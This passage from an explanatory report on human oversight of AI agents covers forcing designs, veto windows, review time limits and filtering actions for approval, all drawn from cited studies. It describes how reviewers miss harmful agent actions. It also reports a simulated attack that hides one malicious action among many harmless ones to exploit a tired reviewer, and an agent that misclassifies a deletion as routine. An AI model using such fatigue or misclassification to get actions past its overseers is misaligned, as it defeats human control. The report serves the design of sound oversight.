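|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
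| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs made people much better at resisting bad advice but hardly changed their overall accuracy, so people probably also rejected some good advice. That may be acceptable when supervising an agent, if failing to stop it when needed does far more damage than stopping it needlessly. Even with the forcing designs, people did worse on questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, and none required a written reason.

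Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which some users saw only part of an explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. These users relied less on wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but a full explanation worked even better.

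Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a setting closer to agent oversight. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

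According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. Overreliance was lower with this question than with the one about a failed step, but no group accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than the people who just clicked "Proceed". In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question.

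That last result may be a mistake. The same analysis also makes people look more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, although the unadjusted figures show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted wrong answers as right, in which case the question about assumptions may have helped. Until this is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence for or against asking such questions.

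### How long to wait

A fixed veto window keeps work moving when the operator is away. It protects the customers only if she can notice the alert and judge it in time, which depends on the task. If 2% of the 3,000 supposed duplicates belong to different people and checking a record takes 15 seconds, the operator can check eight in two minutes, which gives her about a 15% chance of finding a mistake. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check about 150, which would take about 37 minutes. A company could do this calculation for each type of action before choosing a window.

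If the agent pauses until someone answers, the operator never misses a decision because time ran out. But unanswered requests pile up, and she may start approving them in bulk or switch the prompts off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's workload and, when requests accumulate, adding reviewers or pausing the less important agents. The agents then work at a pace the reviewers can handle, instead of the reviewers having to answer within a fixed time.

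Giving operators more time to respond to more serious actions is an attractive compromise, because delay matters less when the possible loss is large. It would be safer to set the time limit by the type and size of the action than by the agent's own judgment of how serious it is, for example by allowing more time for any deletion of more than 100 records. An agent that wrongly believes some records are duplicates may also class their deletion as routine and give the operator only two minutes.

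A company could also set a minimum review time, for example by disabling the approve button for 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues' waiting design is only loosely comparable, because it delayed the AI's advice and let people think about the problem first. Over 200 prompts a day, a 30-second delay would add up to 100 minutes, so it would make sense only for rare and serious actions.

Extra time helps only if people use it well. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were easy to miss. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, because they made generic checks that could not have revealed them. An alert such as "two of these customers have different birth dates" may therefore help more than an extra ten minutes.

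### Asking about fewer actions

Many people try to check everything when they first oversee an AI system. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to review 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases.

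Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who has to approve all of them catches 14% of the harmful ones, about the rate in Anthropic's test with planted commands, so she stops 1.4 on average. Now suppose a filter sends her only 50 actions, including nine of the harmful ones, and lets the other 950 run unseen, including the tenth. She stops more harmful actions with the filter than without it if she catches more than 15.6% of the nine.

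She has good reason to do better than that. Reviewing 1,000 actions at 15 seconds each would take more than four hours. In the same time, she could spend five minutes on each of the 50. Also, 18% of the actions she sees would be harmful instead of 1%, so careful reading would uncover a harmful action much more often.

Whether she would read more carefully is less certain. Even at the 17% rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, she would stop only 1.5 of the nine, hardly more than the 1.4 she stopped without a filter. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only filtered requests were no stricter than people who saw everything, but the unfiltered group had only 18 requests, too few to show how filtering affects someone facing hundreds.

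Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer judges the first 50 actions perfectly, then reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 test actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 22% when a filter sent only the riskiest 72% of actions for review, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has measured in people reviewing agents.

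The same simulation suggests that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. The simulated reviewer began to tire after 25 actions. When a filter sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the filter sent only 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100 harmless actions.

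A company also has to decide whether to ask a reviewer about the 50 suspicious actions or simply block them all. With the earlier losses of 100 for a missed stop and 5 for a needless one, blocking all 50 would give a loss of 305, with 205 from 41 needless stops and 100 from the harmful action that the filter missed. If a reviewer instead approves every harmless action and catches 15.6% of the harmful ones, the loss is about 860. Asking her is better than blocking only if she catches at least 77% of the harmful actions she sees.

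The answer changes if needless stops cause large losses. At 50 per needless stop, blocking the 50 actions causes a loss of 2,150, so it is better to ask even a careless reviewer. When the losses are small, the filter could block suspicious actions by default and let the operator release the ones she needs, much as automated review does in Claude Code.

All these figures depend on how often the reviewer catches harmful actions, which a company can measure. Both *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 14% will find about three and one who catches 77% will find about 15, so the company could use even a small test to decide whether to ask its reviewer about the actions or block them.
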